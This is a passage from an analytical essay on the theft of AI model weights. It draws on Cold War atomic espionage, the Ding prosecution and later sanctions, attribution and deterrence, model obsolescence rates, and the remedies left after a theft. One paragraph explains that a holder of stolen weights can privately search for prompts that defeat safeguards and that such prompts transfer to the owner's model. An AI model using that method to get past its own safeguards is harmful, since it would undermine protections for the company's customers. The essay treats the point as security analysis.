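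According to OSTI, the official explanation for not prosecuting Hall is that the government had too little evidence apart from Venona and considered Venona too valuable to reveal in open court. The Nation finds this unconvincing because Moscow already knew about the programme from Weisband, and prosecutors had convicted Julius Rosenberg without mentioning the cables. The historian Peter Kuznick told the magazine that prosecutors could have charged Hall with lying to the FBI, or indicted his wife to put pressure on him. The Nation suggests that the Air Force protected Hall for the sake of his brother, whom it promoted within two months of the FBI interview and later put in charge of developing its ballistic missiles.

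The official explanation still seems the better one. To convict Hall of lying about espionage, prosecutors would have had to prove the espionage. Greenglass testified against Rosenberg, but neither Sax nor Glauber would talk. Hall married in 1947, after he left the bomb programme, so a conspiracy case against his wife would have been weak. The Air Force may well have been glad that the inquiry ended, but the evidence that it intervened is mostly the timing of a promotion.

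Moscow knew about Venona, but Philby could report what the codebreakers had read only until he left Washington in 1951, and they went on reading old telegrams for decades. Using the cables in court also posed legal problems, which the FBI official Alan Belmont described in a February 1956 memo. Defence lawyers would object that the cables were hearsay. The codebreakers would have to defend their guesses and gaps under cross-examination, and the defence might demand to see other messages. A judge might therefore have kept the cables from the jury even after the government had disclosed Venona.

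### Coplon

The case of Judith Coplon had already shown how hard it was to prosecute a spy while hiding the original source. Coplon, who was not an atomic spy, worked at the Justice Department, where she saw FBI reports on suspected foreign agents. In late 1948, decrypted cables led the FBI to her. Unlike Hall, she was still spying, so agents could collect new evidence. They gave her a false document, followed her to New York, and on 4 March 1949 arrested her with Valentin Gubitchev, a Soviet employee of the United Nations. She had summaries of FBI reports in her handbag.

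Juries convicted Judith Coplon twice, in Washington in 1949 and in New York in 1950, but neither conviction put her in prison. FBI witnesses said that a confidential informant had first made them suspect her, to hide that the suspicion came from decrypted Soviet cables. The Bureau had also tapped her telephones, and courts then excluded evidence obtained from wiretaps. In December 1950 a federal appeals court in New York reversed the second conviction, although Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the decision, thought she was plainly guilty. The agents had arrested her without a warrant, and the trial judge had kept some of the wiretap records from her lawyers, who needed them to find out whether the taps had produced the evidence.

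In 1951 an appeals court in Washington ruled that the arrest was lawful, but ordered a hearing on whether the FBI had listened to Coplon's calls with her lawyer, which would entitle her to a new trial. The government never retried her and dropped the case in 1967. The judge in New York had already suspended Gubitchev's 15-year sentence on condition that he leave the country.

Prosecutors now have more options. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can review secret evidence privately and let the government replace it with a summary. But if the judge decides the summary would deprive the defendant of a fair trial, the government still has to choose between disclosing the secret and weakening or dropping the case.

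That choice could easily arise after a theft of weights. An intelligence agency that learned of the theft from an informant, or by spying inside the rival's network, wouldn't want to lose that source to convict one engineer. The owner may also have secrets to protect, such as a prompt that identifies its models and becomes useless if it gets out during a trial, although a judge can seal that part of the record.

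### Would a believer be deterred?

Hall and Fuchs spied from conviction and may not have compared prison terms at all. Fuchs's biographers tell a story that he expected a death sentence, and his lawyer had to explain that the maximum was 14 years. If he believed that while he was spying, even the prospect of execution didn't deter him.

Penalties meant more to Greenglass, at least after his arrest. He testified against his sister Ethel and her husband, and prosecutors never charged his wife. Decades later he told the journalist Sam Roberts that he had lied about Ethel to protect his wife. The threat to his wife got him to talk in 1950, but it doesn't seem to have mattered much to him in 1944, when discovery was only a distant possibility.

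These four cases can't show how many people the penalties deterred, because there would be no file on a physicist who thought about contacting a Soviet consulate but lost his nerve.

An AI engineer might have a motive like Hall's, such as a belief that no single company or country should control the most capable models. Someone with that belief may accept prison if the theft succeeds, but has much less reason to take the risk if the copying is likely to fail. A transfer limit or a rule requiring a second person's approval could deter that kind of insider more than a longer sentence would.

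Ding seems to have had ordinary ambitions, and there is evidence that he thought about the risk. The Wire China quotes a message he sent to an employee while he was raising money in China in late 2023: "I won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now." When the employee compared him to Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who left America for China in the 1950s after the US government accused him of communism, Ding asked to drop the subject. He flew back in December anyway, planning a short trip. By then he had arranged the misleading badge scans at his California office. Fear of discovery made him more careful, but he had already taken the files.

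### Ding after his arrest

The jury took about three hours to convict Ding in January 2026, and Judge Vince Chhabria spent the next seven months deciding how much of the verdict could stand. Seven of the 14 counts were for theft of trade secrets. The other seven, for economic espionage, also required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controlled.

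Chhabria's doubts were about timing. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state entities dated from September and October 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* quotes Chhabria as saying it was "very hard" to conclude from what Ding did in the autumn that he had that intent in April. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have formed the plan as early as May 2022. They also argued that he had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, after meeting the state entities. The judge answered that they had never presented that download to the jury as a separate theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences".

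On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but upheld his seven theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), concluded from the case that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

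The court established who took the secrets, but not for whom. An insider who copied a model and began looking for a buyer six months later might escape an espionage conviction for the same reason, even if the buyer turned out to be a government. Prosecutors could avoid the problem by also charging the later handover if they could prove it happened, but they had no evidence of a handover by Ding.

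Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They argued that Google had lost nothing, and cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term but a fine of $25,000. The missing day may matter because a theft sentence of a year or more can make a foreign national easier to deport. Ding is appealing his conviction.

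Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but an engineer who looked up real cases would find much shorter sentences. Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving car secrets from Google, got 18 months in 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he had served any of his sentence. Chenguang Gong, who took more than 3,600 files, including some on technology for detecting missile launches, got 46 months, according to the department.

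Besides prison, Ding lost his job, spent more than two years under prosecution and may lose the right to live in the United States. To weigh against those losses, he had an offer of about $14,000 a month from a Chinese company, and the start-up programme MiraclePlus had taken 7 percent of his own company. MiraclePlus's standard terms are $300,000 for that stake, which would value the company at about $4.3 million on paper. A year in prison may be enough to put off an engineer with a good career at Google, but it would be a weak deterrent for somebody whom a foreign government had promised a fortune and a safe home.

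Google took 19 months to discover the main theft, and the courts took another 32 months to sentence Ding. Better monitoring at AI companies would not shorten the second period. The OpenAI engineer's arrest, eleven days after somebody planted the recorder, may worry other insiders more than Ding's sentence does, although the engineer's case has no verdict yet.

### Sanctions on the companies behind Ding

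On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four other Chinese entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists the other four as MiraclePlus, two funds it manages, and a company one of the funds owns. The department determined, without having to prove it to a jury, that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft and that MiraclePlus had provided financial or other support.

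The U.S. government first used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The law covers only thefts since 5 January 2023. Ding had uploaded nearly 600 of his roughly 1,250 documents by the summer of 2022, so the law does not cover those uploads.

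These sanctions could deter people whom a prison sentence can't reach. A Chinese investor with American partners or assets now has a reason to ask what a former Google engineer has taken from the company. But it's unclear how much MiraclePlus knew. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had deceived the programme too, inventing an email address for a Google vice-president so he could write his own reference. Investors might respond by checking founders more carefully, or they might tell founders not to mention Google on stage, which would make the next theft harder to discover.

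China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

### Can attribution deter a government?

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan described attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, in which investigators combine technical traces with intelligence and political judgement. They disagreed with the many writers on cyberwar who had argued that attribution was too uncertain to support deterrence. They thought investigators' success depended partly on how much their government cared about the case. If they are right, the theft of a frontier model would be relatively promising to attribute, because a government would put enormous effort into solving it.

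The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), distinguished the audiences for an attribution. The victim's government has to be confident enough to act. The public and allied governments may want to see evidence before they support retaliation. The culprit knows what it did and needs only a reason to think that the victim knows too. A president can therefore use a decrypted message to threaten another government in private even if no prosecutor could use it, so the secrecy that protected Hall from prosecution need not protect the Soviet Union from such a threat.

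Nye also thought punishment was only one of four ways to deter an attack. Good defences can make an attack more trouble than it is worth, economic ties can mean it also hurts the attacker, and a state may hold back to protect its reputation. The last two work only if the state expects somebody to find out.

There are good reasons to doubt that late attribution would protect a frontier model. Martin Libicki of RAND, in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), asked whether a victim could threaten anything the attacker valued, do so repeatedly, and avoid dangerous escalation. The thief also benefits immediately, while the penalty may come years later, under different leaders on both sides. It is hard to identify any penalty the United States imposed on the Soviet Union specifically for the atomic thefts. By the time the public knew about Fuchs, the Soviets had the bomb, and the stolen secrets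 had helped make them too dangerous to punish severely.

Governments also tolerate a good deal of spying because they do it themselves. In 2015 the United States learned that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the personnel records of about 22 million people. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency, called the records a legitimate intelligence target and said he would have taken China's equivalent if he could. A government might well see a model that can find weaknesses in its military networks as a legitimate target too.

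### The five officers

The best-known test of whether naming thieves deters a state began on 19 May 2014, when the Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese army officers. It accused them of hacking five American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel, and a trade union. The alleged hacking began as early as 2006, about eight years before the charges became public, a lag similar to that for Fuchs. None of the officers has stood trial. China called the charges fabricated and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues.

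Sixteen months later, on 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division at the time, credits the indictment with helping to bring this about. But in the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials had also made it known that they were preparing sanctions. That threat may have mattered more than the charges, which China could ignore, because China still had a chance to avert the sanctions.

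Chinese hacking then appeared to fall. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye reported that the intrusions it detected by suspected Chinese groups had dropped from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by spring 2016. The decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. That timing is consistent with the indictment having had an effect, but FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the army and his efforts to control hackers working for their own profit.

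The decline may also have been smaller than it looked, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. If Chinese agencies moved work from the army's easily detected units to more careful hackers, known thefts would fall even if total thefts did not. In that case, naming the officers could have made thefts take longer to detect without preventing many of them.

Whatever effect there was doesn't seem to have lasted. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempts to break into American technology and drug companies starting the day after the agreement, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating it. Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams called the indictments a failed strategy that December. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* still ranked Chinese state-backed hackers among the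 "greatest and most persistent threats" to American security. That judgement covers all state hacking, including ordinary intelligence work that the agreement never prohibited, so it doesn't prove that commercial theft returned to its old level.

The agreement would leave large gaps even if both sides kept to it. It would not cover an intelligence service that stole a model for its own hackers, because the service would not be seeking a commercial advantage for a company. And if an employee walked out with the weights on a portable drive, that might not count as theft by computer.

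## What can be saved once the theft is known?

The thief still has a copy after the theft is discovered. What the owner can save depends partly on how much the thief has already gained, and a stolen model becomes useful much sooner than a stolen bomb design did. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb nearly four years after Beria received the stolen design, whereas a company can run a stolen weight file as soon as it has suitable computers.

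### How much time the spies saved

The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. That would mean the spies saved two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast that put the first Soviet bomb at about 1951, presumably without accounting for spies. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasts from the time varied widely. In 1948 the Nobel laureate Arthur Compton said he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

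Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they might have worked as fast without it. He grants that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess but still prefers it, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. The saving seems clear for plutonium. The New York Review of Books argues that the spies' reports on working with it, including the use of the metal gallium, must have saved months of trial and error.

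Much of the remaining work had nothing to do with secrets. Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Soviet scientists searching Germany in 1945 found a hundred tons of hidden uranium oxide, which by one account saved them a year in building their first experimental reactor. The find may not have brought the bomb forward by a full year, but it may have been worth a good part of what all the spies contributed.

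Soviet leaders also had to decide whether to believe their spies. A British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but they didn't act on it for about a year, partly because the German army was approaching and Beria suspected a trap. Someone who steals model weights, by contrast, can check them in an afternoon by loading the model and asking it questions.

Even two years may have mattered a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed the Soviet bomb would deter the United States from intervening.

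### How fast a stolen model loses its value

An AI model becomes outdated much faster than a bomb. Suppose its value to a competitor halves every *h* months. If the owner discovers the theft after *L* months, the share of that value already gone is

share gone = 1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*)

If the rival started using the model at once, the same formula gives the share of the total benefit that it has already collected.

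| Theft discovered after | *h* = 3 months | *h* = 6 months | *h* = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 6 months | 75% | 50% | 29% |
| 19 months, as with Ding's main theft | 99% | 89% | 67% |
| 7 years, the lower figure for Fuchs | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The middle column uses six months only as an illustration. One way to estimate *h* is to measure how quickly other people can buy the same ability for less. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks at different dates. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about $0.30 a question in early 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

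The price of a given level of performance fell 13-fold a year on average, halving about every 3.2 months. At first it fell 66 percent a quarter, halving in just under two months. Two years later it was falling 32 percent a quarter, a rate that halves the price in a little over five months.

Price is a reasonable measure of what a theft is worth to a thief who could have bought the same service, but a poor one for an intelligence service that doesn't want an American company to log its questions, or for hackers whom the company would ban. Benchmarks also leave out much of what customers pay for.

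Another estimate of *h* is the time until anyone can download an equally good model for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open models with the best models that companies sold at the time. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Among the major open releases it lists since 2024, the gap at release ranged from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

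A stolen model gives its holder no advantage over other companies once they can download one that is just as good. By this measure, a stolen model would lose all its value after three or four months, rather than half. Both estimates therefore suggest that *h* = 6 is too slow a decline for a model already on sale, and that discovery after 19 months would save almost none of its competitive value.

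The stolen model's value might last longer for two reasons. An insider could take a model months before its release, and Raschka points out that companies may reach these scores privately before the public sees them. The thief could also use the model for AI research. If it helps build a better successor, part of the benefit remains after the stolen model is obsolete.

A short *h* also means the owner lost less to the theft. If free models catch up in three months, someone who steals a released model gains about three months.

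### Danger that doesn't expire

Sella Nevo of RAND accepts that obsolescence matters in the economic race between countries, though he thinks a theft could still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He is more worried about misuse. He told Rodriguez and Harris that if a stolen model can help somebody do something terrible, it doesn't matter that the company has a more capable one a few months later.

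A better model doesn't make an older one less dangerous. If a stolen model can break into a hospital's network, the hospital remains at risk until somebody fixes the network's security flaws. The theft matters less if the same ability becomes freely available anyway, but then more people can carry out such attacks.

Hacking is the best-measured ability. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four to seven months older. The open models of 2025 had been six to ten months behind. Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

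AISI describes this gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. A theft gives one attacker those abilities early, and defenders who don't know about it keep planning as though they had months. If they learned of the theft after two weeks, they would have a reason to hurry while most attackers were still waiting. By 19 months, an open model with the same abilities would probably already be free to download. AISI warns, however, that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

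### The insider and the damage

The next model is the easiest thing to save, because its owner can suspend an employee's access within minutes. Google suspended Ding's access about an hour after the tip. If a company finished a new model every four months, an insider who stayed undetected for 19 months could take four or five.

Removing the spies did less to protect the bomb programme. By the time the codebreakers identified Fuchs, he had apparently stopped passing secrets, and most of the others had left the programme. An insider at an AI company is more likely to still have something new to steal when identified.

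Investigators may want to wait before confronting a suspect, hoping he will lead them to the buyer. The British watched Nunn May for months for this reason but never caught his contact. A company could compromise by leaving the suspect's account working while quietly cutting off its access to newer models.

The owner also has to find out what else was stolen, such as the code that runs the model or the methods that produced it, and what the thief can do with it all. An AI company is better placed than governments were in 1950, because it has an identical copy of the stolen weights and can test what the model can do, including after the safeguards have been trained away. The Americans had to guess how much of his knowledge Fuchs had passed on and how much of that the Soviets had understood.

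The company's own customers may be at risk too. Someone with the weights can use a private machine to search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, and the company can't see the attempts. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that prompts found this way on open models often worked on closed ones as well. Prompts found using the stolen weights would probably work even better on the company's copy of the same model. If the company still sells the model, it might have to retrain it or withdraw it.

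### A competitor that a court can reach

If the stolen model is at another American company, the owner can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, generally within three years of the day it discovered the theft or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A theft that stays hidden for six years can therefore still lead to a lawsuit. But if the evidence was in the owner's access logs all along, the other company's lawyers could argue that a diligent owner would have found it earlier and that the deadline has passed.

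A judge can order the rival to stop using the model and, in extraordinary cases, can have property seized without warning the other side. The court can also award damages for the owner's losses and the rival's gains, or a reasonable royalty. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can award an additional sum of up to twice that amount.

These remedies take time. In February 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber over the self-driving car files that Levandowski had taken. Eleven weeks later a judge ordered Uber to return the files and keep Levandowski away from its work on laser sensors, but did not stop its self-driving car programme. Uber settled a year after the suit began, giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. An AI model with *h* = 6 would lose a quarter of its remaining value in the eleven weeks between the suit and the order.

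Courts also tend to limit an injunction to the length of the head start that the theft gave the rival. That might be years for a self-driving car sensor. But if free alternatives will match a stolen model in three months, the head start could be over before the judge rules. The owner would then be left mainly with a claim for money, which a start-up might be unable to pay.

A court or regulator can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on customers' photos without proper consent. That case involved deceiving customers rather than stealing from a competitor, but a similar order could cover models that a rival had fine-tuned or distilled from a stolen one. The owner would first have to prove that those models came from the stolen one. Deletion might also have to wait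 until after the trial, because the model is evidence and both sides' experts need copies.

Still, most domestic companies would probably obey a deletion order, because they have a lot to lose by cheating. Their engineers can testify, their cloud providers have records of what they run, and an executive who lies about a deletion can go to prison.

### A rival abroad

A victim of theft can use the courts against a foreign company only to the extent that the company has customers, assets or partners in a country whose courts will act. In 2008 engineers left Motorola for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, and took thousands of technical documents and computer code. Motorola sued in 2017, and in 2020 a Chicago jury awarded it about $765 million, which judges later reduced. The suit gave Motorola some leverage because Hytera sold radios in the United States. But by the 2020 verdict, Hytera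 had been selling the disputed products for about a decade. A delay that long would span many generations of AI models.

The US International Trade Commission can block imports made with stolen trade secrets, even if the theft happened abroad. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that this power covers physical goods and not data sent over the internet. The commission might therefore block a phone that contains a stolen model, but not answers sent from a chatbot abroad. Sanctions like those on the companies behind Ding can deter investors and suppliers, but a sanctioned company would still have its copy of the model.

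None of this would work against a foreign intelligence service or an army. Neither has American customers to lose, and no judge can inspect their computers. The owner's government could try to break in and delete the file, but it would have to find every copy, because the other side could restore the model from any backup that was missed.

**Limits on chips** can help even if no one finds the stolen file. They can limit how many copies of a stolen model a state runs and how fast it trains a successor. They can't stop it from running the model at all, since a model the size of Kimi K3 needs only eight suitable processors. China seems to be short of computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at about 7 percent of that of the largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

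Smuggling also weakens the limits on chip exports to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 processors, enough for more than 9,000 copies of a model like K3.

Stealing weights weakens chip limits in another way, because the thief doesn't need the computing power required for training. In 2024 Nevo cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, and said the costs were rising rapidly.

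General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to keep the world's uranium ore in Western hands and claimed in December 1945 to control about 90 percent of the supply. The stolen plutonium design helped the Soviets get around their uranium shortage because it worked with the low-grade ore they had. In 1946 they also found large deposits in their zone of Germany.

### Repairing what the model could attack

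Defenders can start work before anyone knows who stole the model or where it is. The owner can use its own copy to look for the weaknesses that the thief's copy would find, and warn the organisations that need to fix them. The search is cheap. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two of the strongest models of the previous winter, cost about $85.

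The repairs take longer, because thousands of organisations have to install them, and some run old equipment that is hard to update. Defences against help with biological weapons are different and probably slower to put in place. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could check their orders more strictly, but someone would have to persuade them all.

The thief may also learn from a warning that the owner knows. If an informant revealed the theft, an intelligence agency might want to delay the warning or make it so vague that few people act on it. Secrecy about Venona similarly delayed the FBI's investigations. The owner could partly avoid this problem by presenting the repairs as routine.

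### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

Inspectors can check a country's nuclear material by adding it up. When South Africa gave up its bombs, international inspectors compared the enriched uranium it declared with the amount its plants could have produced. If some had been missing, the totals would have differed. Inspectors can't account for copies of a weight file this way, because making another copy uses only disk space.

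Investigators who find copies can't be sure they have found them all. If a rival had ten copies and investigators had a 95 percent chance of finding each one, they would have only a 60 percent chance of finding all ten, and they wouldn't know that there were ten. A search for the exact file would also miss a compressed or fine-tuned version, because its contents differ. Even a physical copy can be hard to find. FBI agents dug through the county landfill for Lee's missing tapes and didn't find them.

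Takedown requests work only on copies posted in public, so they don't help against a thief who keeps the model secret. Even public copies can be hard to remove. When Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, the company asked websites to take it down. But people were already sharing it through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central copy to remove. It is also unclear whether copyright, the usual basis for such requests, protects a set of numbers that no person wrote.

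A court-ordered deletion therefore relies on a promise backed by penalties. That may be enough for a company whose executives fear prison, but an owner should assume that a foreign state still has the model.

### What late knowledge bought in 1950

Exposing the atomic spies didn't take anything back from the Soviets. Codebreakers identified Fuchs at about the time of the first Soviet test. Nearly all the military benefit of the theft was still to come, but the Soviets already had the design, the plutonium and a finished bomb.

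Discovering Fuchs's spying did stop some further losses. He could no longer advise on British bombs or return to his Soviet contacts. His case also led investigators to Julius Rosenberg, whose group had been supplying Moscow with military electronics.

The discovery also changed American policy, though perhaps not wisely. Four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. It isn't clear whether the confession affected that order, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) concludes that the case definitely influenced his second order, in March 1950, which turned the work into a crash programme. Officials feared that Fuchs had given Moscow a long head start on the new weapon, but the design he knew about was probably unworkable.

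Exposing the spies also harmed diplomacy. Fuchs's arrest helped end negotiations between Britain and the United States over sharing nuclear secrets. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that the discovery of Nunn May's spying in 1946 had already made it less likely that governments would hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body.
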